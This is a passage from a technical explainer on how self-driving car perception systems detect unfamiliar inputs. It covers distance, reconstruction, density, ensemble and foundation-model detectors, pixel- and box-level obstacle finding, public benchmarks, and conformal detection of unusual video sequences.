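Here, f is the feature vector of the new image, μ_c is the average vector of class c, and Σ_c is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within the class and how they vary together. Lee and colleagues used one matrix for all classes, while Nitsch and colleagues calculated one for each.

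For example, a class might have two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 among the training images. An image 3 above the average on the first feature has a distance of 3, but an image 3 above the average on the second has a distance of only 0.6, because training images often differ that much on that feature. If the cluster is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell-shaped normal distribution in every direction, the distance gives a probability. About 1% of known images would lie at least as far out as the first image, compared with 84% for the second.

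Real clusters may have other shapes. If the class "lorry" contains fire engines and flatbeds, its average lies somewhere between the two, where there may be no lorries at all, and an unfamiliar object that lands there gets a low distance. The method also depends on the features. A network that never needed to represent fur to tell cars from pedestrians may give a deer an ordinary vector, and no distance measure can restore what the network left out. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) mentions one way to reduce this problem, which is to combine distances from several layers of the network. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* also lists cosine similarity as an alternative. It compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their length:

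cos(f, μ) = (f · μ) / (|f| × |μ|)

Nearest-neighbour detection doesn't assume that feature vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution. The detector stores the feature vectors of the training images, finds the k nearest to the new image's vector, and uses the distance to the k-th as its score for unfamiliarity. Yiyou Sun and colleagues published this version in 2022. If k were 1, a single mislabelled or unusual training image would make everything near it look familiar, so engineers use a larger value.

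In the lorry example, an object between the fire engines and the flatbeds would now be far from its neighbours and get a high score. But the car has to store many vectors and search them for every image. The choice of k also matters. If the training data contains only three images of a rare European sign and k is 10, the detector will probably flag the sign even though it appeared in training.

### Rebuilding the image

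An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a much shorter code and rebuilds the image from that code. It is trained on ordinary images, and because the code is too short to hold every pixel, the network has to rely on patterns those images share. An image without these patterns should be harder to rebuild. The unfamiliarity score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

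*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that earlier work by the same team used this error as a safety mechanism in an automotive safety case. Sämann and Gross (2023) reported an apparently perfect result with a similar method in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*. They froze a network that assigns a class to each pixel of a street scene, then added a second output branch that learned to rebuild the input image. Because the original network was frozen, the new branch could not make it worse at its original task.

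Their images came from Synthia, a set of computer-generated drives. The training data consisted of 2,392 images of dawn. For testing, they used 1,775 dawn images from other drives as known inputs and 13,921 images of other conditions, including summer, night, fog and rain, as unknown ones. They measured quality in decibels, where a higher value means a better reconstruction:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

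With pixel values between 0 and 1, 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 per pixel. Most known images scored between 18 and 22 dB, and most unknown ones between 13 and 20 dB. Sämann and Gross then averaged the values over 50 consecutive images, which removed the overlap between the two groups, and reported 100% correct detection.

This averaging suits a lasting change such as nightfall, but it is too slow for an object in the road. The simulated camera produced five images per second, so 50 images took 10 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 m in that time. A faster camera would shorten the delay, but consecutive images would be more alike, so averaging them would help less.

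The groups were also unusually easy to separate. Because the network was trained only on dawn images, a normal summer day counted as unknown. A real car's training data would include summer, night and rain, so its known images would vary much more and overlap more with the unknown ones. Each simulated drive also had one fixed label, whereas on a real road the weather changes gradually and the lens gets dirty. The perfect score applies only to these drives, and Sämann and Gross call their work a proof of concept.

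The method would probably have missed a mattress. Suppose an ordinary image has a mean squared error of 0.01, which gives a score of 20 dB. If a mattress covers 1% of the image and the error there is ten times as large, the average error rises to 0.0109. The score falls to 19.6 dB, well within the range of ordinary images.

An autoencoder may also rebuild an unfamiliar object well if the object is smooth and plain, so a low reconstruction error does not prove that the input is familiar. Hodge and colleagues note that the error is a less accurate signal for inputs near the edge of the training distribution, and that combining it with the Mahalanobis distance of the autoencoder's code can help. These methods are also slow, which *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) names as a key disadvantage.

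### Estimating how probable an input is

The most direct approach is to model the distribution of the training data, p(x), and to flag any input to which the model gives a low density. The score is −log p(x). One such model, a Gaussian mixture, describes the data as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clusters:

p(f) = π_1 N(f; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_K N(f; μ_K, Σ_K)

The weights π add up to 1, and N is the normal distribution with the given average and covariance. A normalising flow can describe more complicated shapes. It learns a reversible function g that turns the data into a standard normal distribution, whose density is easy to calculate, and then corrects for the way g stretches or squeezes the space:

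p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) × |det J(f)|

J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant measures the stretching around f.

In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that a density model can give unfamiliar images a high density, although researchers had expected a good model to give them a low one. They trained density models on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers a higher density than the photographs, including those they were trained on.

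The reason is partly geometric. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it (the square root of 1,000), because the centre is a tiny part of the space. The density at the centre is about e^500 times as high as at a typical sample. Similarly, the average of many photographs is a grey blur that resembles none of them but may have a very high density. Images of house numbers are smoother and less varied than the photographs in CIFAR-10, which puts them closer to the dense centre.

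Researchers have tried several remedies. A typicality test flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Jie Ren and colleagues proposed a likelihood ratio in 2019. They trained a second model on randomly altered copies of the training data, so that it learned general properties such as smoothness but little about the content, and subtracted its result:

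ratio = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Suppose a photograph has log densities of −5,000 under the main model and −5,600 under the background model, while a house number has −4,000 and −4,050. The house number has the higher density under the main model, but its log ratio is only 50, compared with 600 for the photograph, so the ratio correctly marks it as less familiar. The method depends on how someone chooses to alter the training data for the background model. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* describes a related argument that detection should compare the density of known data with an estimated density of unknown data.

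Developers can also model the density of features instead of pixels, because a feature vector has fewer dimensions and is less dominated by smoothness. Nitsch and colleagues add that flows need too much memory for large inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* points out that density alone does not distinguish a rare known input from an unknown one, so even a perfect density model would have this problem. For example, a rare European sign and a Chinese sign can both have a low density, although the developer meant the car to handle only the European one.

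### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that perform the same task. In the version that Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described in 2016, the networks learn from the same data but start from different random values. They end up giving similar answers where the training data constrained them and can differ elsewhere. A detector can measure their disagreement with entropy, H, which is 0 when all the probability lies on one class and highest when it is spread evenly:

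H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_N log p_N)

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of the networks' own H

Suppose the networks' average prediction for an object is 50% "cyclist" and 50% "pedestrian", which has an entropy of 0.69. Every network may have given 50% to each class, perhaps because someone is pushing a bicycle or because the image is blurred. Each network's own entropy is then also 0.69, and the disagreement, which is the difference between the two values, is 0. Alternatively, half of the networks may have given 100% to "cyclist" and the other half 100% to "pedestrian". Each network's own entropy is then 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. This second case suggests that the networks lack knowledge about this kind of object, and more training data could help, whereas it might not in the first case.

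Running five networks takes roughly five times as much computing time as running one. Monte Carlo dropout, a method by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, needs only one network but runs it many times with random parts switched off. Nitsch and colleagues tested it with 100 runs per image, and they consider repeated runs unsuitable for a car with limited computing power and little time to react.

Networks with the same training data can also make the same mistake. If that data contains no deer, they may all classify a deer as a car. Mixing different types of network makes this less likely. Hodge and colleagues conclude that ensembles and dropout are not sufficient for most safety-critical uses while a system is running, but can help with testing before release.

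### Detectors built into the network and wrapped around it

Hodge and colleagues call a detector that is part of the driving network a filter, and a separate algorithm around it a wrapper. In their classification, the maximum softmax probability and the energy score are filters, because they use values that the network calculates anyway. A filter therefore adds almost no computation. But how well it works depends on the network, as the noise images showed for VGG16, and retraining the network changes the detector too.

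A wrapper can judge the input independently. Developers can also train it to recognise inputs that look familiar but make the network fail, such as the road sign that the network never learned despite having enough examples. But wrappers need extra computing time, and many work with only one network. The border between the two types is not sharp. Hodge and colleagues count a Mahalanobis detector as a wrapper, although it takes its features from inside the network.

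Nitsch and colleagues trained a classifier alongside a second network that generated artificial images designed to lie near the boundary between classes. The classifier learned to give these images equal probabilities for all classes. After training, the researchers calculated the average and spread of the logits for each class and scored new images by their distance from the most likely class. The image generator is used only during training, so it adds no computation in the car.

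The researchers tested this on cut-outs of road users from two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, with everyday photographs from ImageNet as the unknown inputs. The extra training improved detection compared with ordinary training, and cosine similarity was among the best scores in every experiment. ImageNet contains some cars, which the researchers counted as unknown, but most of its photographs have nothing to do with roads, so they are probably easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a deer recorded by a car's camera at dusk.

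Both types of detector also work less well when people label the training data carelessly. Hodge and colleagues report that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues studied 20 detection methods and found that wrong labels clearly reduced performance. Many of the methods could not distinguish unknown images from known images that the network had misclassified.

### Features from foundation models

Newer detectors often take their features from a vision foundation model, a large network trained on a huge and varied collection of images rather than on one driving dataset. Such a model may represent fur even if no animal appears in the car's training data. Keser, Orhan and colleagues tested four of these models in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025): CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO.

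The detector built by Keser and colleagues runs a foundation model on every image in the driving system's training set, fits a density model to the resulting features and then scores new images against it. Fitting the density model requires no examples of unknown inputs. The detector also doesn't need access to the driving network's internals, which is useful if another company supplied that network. A developer still has to set a threshold score for treating an image as unfamiliar, and in a January 2025 version of their paper, they set it with a few known and unknown examples.

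The known images were street scenes from the Cityscapes collection. The unknown ones were photographs of real obstacles on roads, Cityscapes scenes with objects inserted by software, and scenes with artificial fog or rain. Keser and colleagues use FPR95 the other way round, setting the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the known images and reporting the share of unknown images that it misses. The table gives the AUROC, with the share of missed images in brackets.

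| Detector | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.50 (97%) | 0.50 (97%) | 0.49 (99%) | 0.50 (99%) |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 (78%) | 0.49 (91%) | 0.57 (88%) | 0.42 (94%) |
| GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients | 0.80 (43%) | 0.45 (94%) | 0.98 (6%) | 0.99 (0%) |
| Flow on features from a network trained on ImageNet | 0.86 (44%) | 0.91 (53%) | 0.92 (35%) | 0.99 (5%) |
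| Flow on features from Grounding DINO | 0.95 (16%) | 0.99 (2%) | 1.00 (0%) | 1.00 (2%) |

The last two rows use the same type of network and the same density model, so the difference comes mainly from what each network learned beforehand. The density model also matters. With Grounding DINO features, a simple average of cosine similarities reached an AUROC of only 0.60 on the inserted objects, compared with 0.99 for the flow. Larger feature vectors did not always give better results. The biggest version of DINOv2 produces 1,536 numbers per image, twice as many as Grounding DINO, but with a flow it missed 46% of the real obstacles.

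The energy score did no better than guessing, but this does not show that it is useless. Keser and colleagues calculated the first three scores inside a network that classifies every pixel, whereas the energy score was designed for classifiers that give one answer per image. An obstacle that fills a small part of a street scene may hardly affect a score for the whole image. This would also explain why GradNorm detected fog and rain almost perfectly but did worse than chance on inserted objects.

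Even the best detector in the table had trouble with milder and more natural changes. It missed 36% of images with light artificial fog and 35% of those with real rain, but only 2% of real night scenes. It also missed about one in six of the real obstacles. The obstacle photographs may differ from Cityscapes in other ways, such as the type of street, so the detector may have flagged some of them because of the surroundings. The researchers compared many combinations and highlighted the best, so a developer who uses that one should expect somewhat worse results on new roads.

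The researchers acknowledge that running a foundation model may take a lot of computing power. Such a detector would also miss a sign that appears often in the training data but that the driving network failed to learn.

*OpenOOD* (2022) attributes unfair comparisons between detectors and inconclusive results to the lack of a common benchmark. In April 2026, researchers presented a driving benchmark at AST, a conference on automated software testing. It covers nine detectors from four families: reconstruction, density, distance and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The researchers used simulated and real driving images and created the unknown inputs by applying three weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack (small image changes designed to cause errors). They measured accuracy at several thresholds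 as well as computing time.

In the AST benchmark, distance-based detectors gave the best and most consistent results, closely followed by density-based ones. Reconstruction and adversarial networks varied more from test to test and were less reliable under attacks and complex changes. Nearest neighbours, which also measure distance, did poorly in the table above, but that comparison used different features and different unknown inputs. A distance-based detector's results depend on the features it uses, so developers cannot choose a type of detector from a published ranking without testing it on their own network. The benchmark also changed the appearance of whole images and added no new objects, so its ranking may not hold for an unfamiliar object such as a mattress.

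*Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) points out that detectors based on density, distance or reconstruction do not clearly explain why they flagged an input. A score for the whole image could be the same for fog, a dirty lens or a mattress 30 m ahead. The car can slow down for any of these, but to steer around the mattress it needs a detector that scores individual pixels or objects.

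## How does the car find objects it was never trained to recognise?

As with the reconstruction error, a small object hardly affects a score for the whole image. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) tested a detector that averages each of a network's features over all positions in the image and compares the averages with those of the training images. They added white rectangles of different sizes to street images. The detector separated altered from ordinary images perfectly when the rectangle covered more than about 12% of the image, but became unreliable below about 0.7%.

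Suppose the taxi's camera has 2,048 × 1,024 pixels and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so an object w metres wide at a distance of d metres appears 2,000 × w/d pixels wide. A mattress 1.5 m wide and 0.3 m high, lying 50 m ahead, appears 60 pixels wide and 12 pixels high and covers 0.03% of the image. It covers 0.7% only when it is about 11 m away, a distance the car travels in 0.8 seconds at 50 km/h.

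To find the mattress earlier, software can score each pixel, draw boxes around anything that resembles an object, or check whether the space ahead is occupied.

### Scoring each pixel

Anomaly segmentation builds on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. It usually works like this:

1. The network calculates one logit per class for each pixel.
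2. The software converts the logits into an OOD score for that pixel, using the same formulas as for a whole image.
3. Pixels with scores beyond a threshold form a mask of unknown areas.
4. The software joins neighbouring pixels in the mask into regions and discards the tiny ones.
5. Depth measurements from lidar or a pair of cameras give each region a position on the road.

Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, survey these methods and explain why the highest class probability is a poor measure of how familiar an object is. Similar classes, such as different types of vehicle, split the probability between them, so an ordinary lorry can score as less familiar than a mattress. The highest logit avoids this problem because logits don't have to add up to a fixed total.

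Detection improves a great deal if developers also train the network on sample unknown objects, a technique called outlier exposure. They cut animals or household items out of other photographs, paste them into street scenes and train the network to flag those pixels. This retraining often makes the network slightly worse at its original task. The RPL method avoids this by freezing the original network and training a separate module to flag the unknown pixels.

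Another group of methods uses a second network to rebuild the camera image from the first network's labels. If the first network labels a mattress as road, the second network draws road there, and comparing the two images reveals the mistake. The comparison has to ignore harmless differences, such as a car drawn in another colour.

More recent methods use large pretrained models. S2M, for example, takes a map of pixel scores and draws boxes around suspicious areas. The Segment Anything Model then traces the outline of whatever is in each box. This gives a clean shape instead of scattered pixels, but S2M can miss a very small obstacle if the original scores did not highlight it.

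### Drawing a box around an unknown object

An object detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a class. It can give an unknown object the wrong class or fail to draw a box around it at all. *UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the missing box as more critical, because a car that mistakes an obstacle for another road user may still respond much as it would have with the correct class.

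In December 2024, they presented a detector that can run fast enough for a moving car. UNCOVER adds an "unknown" class to an existing detector and trains it on street scenes mixed with everyday photographs, which contain many more kinds of object. But the extra class may still cover only the kinds in those photographs, so the detector also learns to predict an occupancy score for every box:

occupancy = area of the box that overlaps any labelled object / total area of the box

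For example, a badly placed box with an area of 100 might contain half of each of two parked cars, which have an area of 80 each. The cars fill 80 of the 100 units, so the occupancy is 0.8. A common alternative, intersection over union, divides the overlap between the box and one car by the total area they cover together, which gives 40/140, or 0.29. This low value reflects the box's poor placement, but it also makes the detector more likely to discard a box that clearly contains something. Detectors often place boxes poorly around unfamiliar objects, so occupancy is better for finding them. When the ordinary filter would discard a box with high enough predicted occupancy, UNCOVER keeps the box and labels it unknown.

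Shadows and road markings can also produce boxes. If depth measurements are available, UNCOVER checks how depth changes inside each box. On a flat road, distance increases steadily from the bottom of the box to the top, whereas the front of an upright object is at nearly the same distance throughout. The software discards a box if too few of its pixels show the upright pattern. Across the detectors and datasets tested, this filter reduced the rate of false detections on the road by 18.4% on average. It also raised the share of unknown objects found by 4.1%, because only the 100 highest-ranked boxes counted and removing false ones made room for others. The filter works mainly at short range, where depth measurements are good enough. It could also discard a steel plate lying flat on the road.

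Schmarje and colleagues also compared UNCOVER with detectors that search for objects by name. They asked language models to list things that might turn up on a road, then gave the names to two of these detectors. One, Grounding DINO, found more of the unknown objects than UNCOVER on two datasets but was too slow for real-time use. This approach also requires a person or language model to have thought of the object beforehand.

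### Detecting filled space without a class

A car can detect an obstacle without having been trained on what objects look like. Lidar records a point wherever a surface reflects its pulses, whether or not the surface belongs to a known class. The software estimates the height of the road surface, removes the points that lie on it and groups the remaining points into clusters. A cluster in the car's path counts as an obstacle, and as an unknown one if no classified object occupies the same place.

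Because single measurements can be wrong, many systems combine them in an occupancy grid. The software divides the surroundings into small cells and stores the probability that each is occupied. Suppose a cell starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and each reflection from it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. After three reflections, the odds are about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. A pulse that passes through the cell lowers the odds.

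Distance limits this method as well. If the lidar's beams are 0.2° apart vertically, they are 17 cm apart at 50 m, so only one or two rows of points hit the mattress. At 100 m, the gap is 35 cm and the beams may miss it. Lidar can also register spray and exhaust fumes as filled space. Requiring more reflections reduces these false obstacles but delays the detection of real ones.

Cameras can do something similar if the software learns only what the road looks like and treats everything else on it as an obstacle. Both approaches can also be combined with learning from unlabelled data. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) trains a world model, a network that represents how normal surroundings look, on unlabelled camera and lidar recordings and detects anomalies as departures from it.

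### What the public test sets contain

Researchers compare these methods on a few public image collections. *Fishyscapes* (2019) combined street scenes containing inserted objects with real photographs from an older collection, Lost and Found. *Segment Me If You Can* (Chan, Lis and colleagues) later set up separate tests for anomalies, which are objects that fit none of the classes in the Cityscapes dataset, and for obstacles, which are anything on the road that is not drivable surface. The table follows the survey by Zhao and colleagues.

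| Test set | Test images | Content | Area scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,068 | Real photographs of 37 types of small obstacle in 13 street settings | Road only |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Cityscapes scenes with animals and household items pasted in | Road and surroundings |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | A selection from Lost and Found with the roadside labelled as well | Road and surroundings |
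| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | Real photographs with at least one unusual object anywhere in the scene | Road and surroundings |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | Real photographs of obstacles on various roads, in different light and weather | Road only |

On these sets, FPR95 is the rate of wrongly flagged pixels rather than whole images. Even a low value can be a problem. If the road fills 700,000 pixels, an FPR95 of 0.2% means 1,400 wrongly flagged pixels, about twice as many as the mattress covers at 50 m. Scattered errors matter less than errors that form a region that looks like an obstacle.

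The F1 score therefore counts objects. With TP for objects found, FP for false regions and FN for objects missed,

F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN)

A method that finds 8 of 10 obstacles and reports 4 false ones scores 16/22, or 73%. The benchmark averages this over several requirements for how closely a region must match an object. Zhao and colleagues list these results for the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks:

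| Method | Anomaly FPR95 | Anomaly F1 | Obstacle FPR95 | Obstacle F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.0% | 5.4% | 16.6% | 6.3% |
| DUIR, which rebuilds the image from labels | 25.9% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| RPL, trained on pasted-in objects | 7.2% | 30.2% | 0.09% | 56.7% |
| PixOOD, which uses a foundation model and no sample unknowns | 54.3% | 19.8% | 0.30% | 50.8% |
| EAM, which scores whole regions | 4.1% | 60.9% | 0.52% | 75.6% |
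| S2M, which traces outlines | 1.0% | 60.4% | 0.02% | 65.0% |

Methods can rank differently on the two measures. On the obstacle track, EAM wrongly flags over five times as many pixels as RPL but has a much higher F1 score. PixOOD does well on obstacles and poorly on anomalies, so a method's result for objects on the road is weak evidence of how it performs on a whole street scene.

The highest obstacle F1 score in the survey is 78.4%, for a method that uses features from the Segment Anything Model. Two papers from 2026 report no better results on the measures they share with the survey. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* reaches an obstacle F1 of 70.1%, up from 69.8% for the method it extends. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* reports an anomaly FPR95, where lower is better, of 2.9% without training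 on sample unknowns, compared with 1.0% for S2M. The benchmark has a public leaderboard, so newer entries may have beaten all of these results.

### Box detectors, speed and fog

Schmarje and colleagues converted the labelled regions in some of these collections into boxes to compare UNCOVER with RPL and an older segmentation method, PEBAL. The first four columns give the share of unknown objects each method found among its 100 highest-ranked boxes.

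| Method | Cityscapes | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 11% | 45% | 13% | 53% | 2.8 |
| RPL | 21% | 70% | 19% | 84% | 3.3 |
| UNCOVER | 16% | 50% | 100% | 82% | 26.3 |

The perfect result on the anomaly track is weaker evidence than it seems. All results on that track are multiples of 1/16, which suggests the test included only 16 objects, and the researchers think that converting the segmentation masks into boxes disadvantaged the other two methods on large objects. On Cityscapes, where the unknown objects include bins, bags and trailers that are often small or partly hidden, UNCOVER missed about five out of six.

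The difference in speed is clearer. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.5 m in the time UNCOVER takes to process an image, but 4.3 m in the time RPL takes. Zhao and colleagues want researchers to test whether the large pretrained models behind many of the best segmentation scores can run on a car's limited hardware. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) aims to speed up one such method.

Most test sets contain either unfamiliar objects or unfamiliar weather, but a car may encounter both at once. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to the Lost and Found dataset and tested two segmentation methods, U3HS and P2F, neither of which needs examples of unknown objects for training. They also ran their whole-image detector on the same scenes. The visibility figures below are rough conversions from the fog densities they used.

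| Visibility | U3HS, FPR95 | P2F, FPR95 | Whole-image detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | 26% | 17% | – |
| 600 m | 45% | 16% | 0.61 |
| 300 m | 44% | 15% | 0.70 |
| 150 m | 41% | 18% | 0.88 |

U3HS performed much worse even in the thinnest fog, which the whole-image detector barely distinguished from clear weather. The ODD monitor would not help either, because even the thickest fog in the test is within the taxi's 100 m visibility limit. P2F was hardly affected, so the weakness is in U3HS, not in anomaly segmentation in general. However, the artificial fog only makes distant parts of the image paler, and leaves out wet roads, glare and drops on the lens. Schmidt and colleagues give no running times for these methods.

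### How pasted-in and staged objects flatter a detector

A pasted-in object often shows signs of editing, such as an unnaturally sharp edge, a missing shadow or light from the wrong direction. Fishyscapes Static also places and scales its objects at random, so a dog can be the size of a car. A network can learn to recognise these signs instead of unfamiliar objects. It will then score well on other pasted-in objects but may miss a real mattress.

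The risk is greatest if both the training and the test images contain pasted-in objects, as when a method that uses outlier exposure is tested on Fishyscapes Static. Researchers can check for this problem by also pasting in known objects, such as cars. If the detector flags the cars too, it is probably responding to the pasting. RPL's good results on the real photographs of the obstacle track suggest that it learned more than how to spot pasting, but they don't show how it would perform on objects unlike those in the benchmark.

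Lidar has the same problem. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) warn in *Detecting What Matters* against adding an unknown object's points to an existing scan, because the strength of the reflections can differ noticeably around the inserted object.

Staged scenes avoid these traces but are still easier than ordinary traffic in some respects. A photographer who puts a box on an empty street usually leaves it in plain view. Successive frames of one scene also provide few independent tests, so Fishyscapes removed many of these repeated frames from Lost and Found. Because every image on the anomaly track contains an anomaly, the track cannot measure how often a method would raise a false alarm on an uneventful drive.

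Bogdoll generates unusual scenes in a simulator because creating them on real roads is often dangerous or infeasible. The same graphics software draws both the unknown object and the street, so the image has none of the traces that pasting in an object would leave. A detector still has to work on real sensor data, however.

### What a label adds

For some decisions, an object's position matters more than its class. Taha and colleagues trained a detector to label every object as harmful or harmless according to whether it overlaps a danger zone in front of the car. The zone is about as wide as a lane, turns with the steering, and has a length in metres of

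2 × speed in m/s + minimum safe distance

The detector draws a three-dimensional box around each object using a front camera, lidar, the car's speed and its steering angle. The researchers trained it on 33,802 samples from the CARLA driving simulator and tested it on 6,351 others, which included 11 types of object missing from the training data, such as barrels, hay bales and shopping bags. They measured mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. For objects in the danger zone, the detector scored 0.74 on familiar types and 0.71 on new types when only wrong labels on real objects counted as errors. The score for new types fell to 0.65 when detections that matched no object all counted against them too. The most common labelling mistake was calling an object harmful one or two samples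 too early, which is usually safe.

This suggests that a detector can learn to find objects without knowing their class, at least in a simulator where new objects come from the same software as the training objects. The paper gives no running time. The danger zone is too simple for fast roads. A car that starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows by 6 m/s each second needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h and 78 m from 100 km/h. Over the same speeds, the zone grows only from 28 m to 56 m, plus the fixed minimum distance. Taha and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

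An object's position and size don't show whether it is dangerous to hit. A plastic bag and a rock of the same size can produce similar bounding boxes and fill the same cells of an occupancy grid. Braking hard for the bag could cause a rear-end collision, while driving over the rock could damage the steering or the battery. The planner needs information about the object's weight and hardness, which even a broad class such as "soft litter" or "solid debris" can provide.

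When the car can't classify an object, other measurements can narrow the possibilities. An object that flutters or drifts with the wind is probably light, and a strong radar reflection suggests metal. Neither sign is conclusive, since a drifting bag can catch on something heavy and a rock may reflect radar weakly. Even a correct label can mislead, because a plastic bag might contain bricks.

Knowing an object's class also helps the car predict how it will move. A mattress will probably stay where it is, whereas a deer may jump. If the prediction software keeps changing an object's class, it can lose track of where the object is heading, as happened with the pedestrian in the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

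Different parts of the software may also classify the same place differently. Zhao and colleagues note that RPL can flag a region as unknown while the original segmentation network labels it as ordinary road. The planner needs a rule for such conflicts. For example, it could treat the region as an obstacle until lidar has measured the road surface there and detected nothing above it.

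## How does the car notice that familiar things are combined in an unfamiliar event?

A car's training data may contain thousands of lorries and thousands of traffic lights, but no lorry carrying traffic lights. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Teslas that encountered such a lorry. The display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car, and the driver-assistance system disengaged. Other Teslas braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards.

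Elhafsi and colleagues call an unusual combination of individually familiar things a semantic anomaly. It differs from a semantic shift, in which the object itself is new to the model.

### Why checking one frame or one object is not enough

The billboard does show a stop sign, so a classifier that labels it "stop sign" with 99% confidence is correct. The sign's features are also close to those of other stop signs, and every pixel belongs to a known class, so detectors that score images, objects or pixels are unlikely to flag it. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that even a perception model that estimated its own uncertainty perfectly could report the sign without treating it as unfamiliar. Common driving datasets such as BDD100K are little help for training because they do not separate working traffic lights from those a car should ignore.

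The unfamiliar part may be how objects relate to each other, such as a sign printed on a billboard, or how the scene changes over time. In a traffic break, for example, a police car weaves across the lanes of a motorway to hold back the traffic behind it. The weaving becomes visible only over several seconds, because each frame shows just a police car in a lane.

### Comparing a stretch of video with ordinary driving

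In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) built a detector that judges 16 consecutive frames at a time. It is meant for events in which each frame looks ordinary but the sequence does not, such as a car skidding or a frozen camera that keeps sending the same normal picture.

The detector works as follows:

1. Researchers take windows of 16 frames from ordinary drives and alter each in one of five ways: they double the speed, shuffle the frames, reverse them, reverse only the second half, or change nothing.
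2. They train a network to recognise which alteration they made.
3. In use, the software alters the current window in a randomly chosen way and measures how badly the network identifies the alteration. A larger error means a less familiar window.

The network can distinguish a reversed drive from a normal one because it has learned how things usually move. When the camera freezes, the reversed and shuffled windows are identical to the original, so the network can't distinguish them.

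To turn the error into a decision, Kaur and colleagues use conformal anomaly detection, which compares a new score with scores from ordinary recordings that the network did not learn from. These recordings form the calibration set, and the comparison gives a p-value:

p = (number of calibration windows that score at least as high + 1) / (number of calibration windows + 1)

Suppose the calibration set has 99 windows, and only one scores at least as high as the new window. The p-value is 2/100, or 0.02. If the new window comes from the same kind of driving as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The chance of a p-value below 0.05 is therefore at most 5%, whichever network or scoring method is used. This lets a developer set an upper limit on the false alarm rate in advance, which an ordinary threshold does not guarantee. But it does not limit how many unfamiliar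 events the detector misses.

One alteration may happen to fool the detector, so Kaur and colleagues repeat the test with several random alterations and combine the p-values by Fisher's method. If t is the product of n p-values, the combined value is

t × (1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

Three p-values of 0.1 give t = 0.001 and a combined value of about 0.03. The combined value would raise a flag at a threshold of 0.05, though none of the three would alone. Combining p-values mattered in the researchers' tests on simulated drives. They had only 13 calibration drives and took one window from each, so a single p-value could never fall below 1/14, or about 0.07.

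The guarantee holds only if the calibration windows and the new window are independent and come from the same source, so the researchers took only one window per drive. A strict guarantee for a whole sequence would also need a fresh calibration set for every window, which is too slow for a car. With a fixed set, the false alarm rate in their experiment matched the chosen rate on average, but it can be higher on a particular drive. Even at exactly 5%, a taxi that tests one window per second would average three false alarms a minute.

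Software can reduce this problem by adding up evidence from successive windows. For example, it can start a score at 1 and multiply it by 0.5/√p after each window, where p is that window's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. The score is a martingale, meaning that ordinary, independent windows leave it unchanged on average. With such windows, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the drive. Two consecutive p-values of 0.01 raise it from 1 to 25. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the 5% bound is only approximate unless the software spaces the windows out.

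On simulated drives with artificial fog, snow or darkness, CODiT had AUROCs from 0.97 to nearly 1. On average, it raised its first flag within two windows of the first window that counted as unfamiliar. An older conformal detector that scored single images by their reconstruction error had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53 on the same drives. On real videos of skidding cars, CODiT's AUROC was about 0.91 with all five alterations and between 0.85 and 0.88 with only three. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) had already shown that conformal detection can run about as fast as the driving network it monitors.

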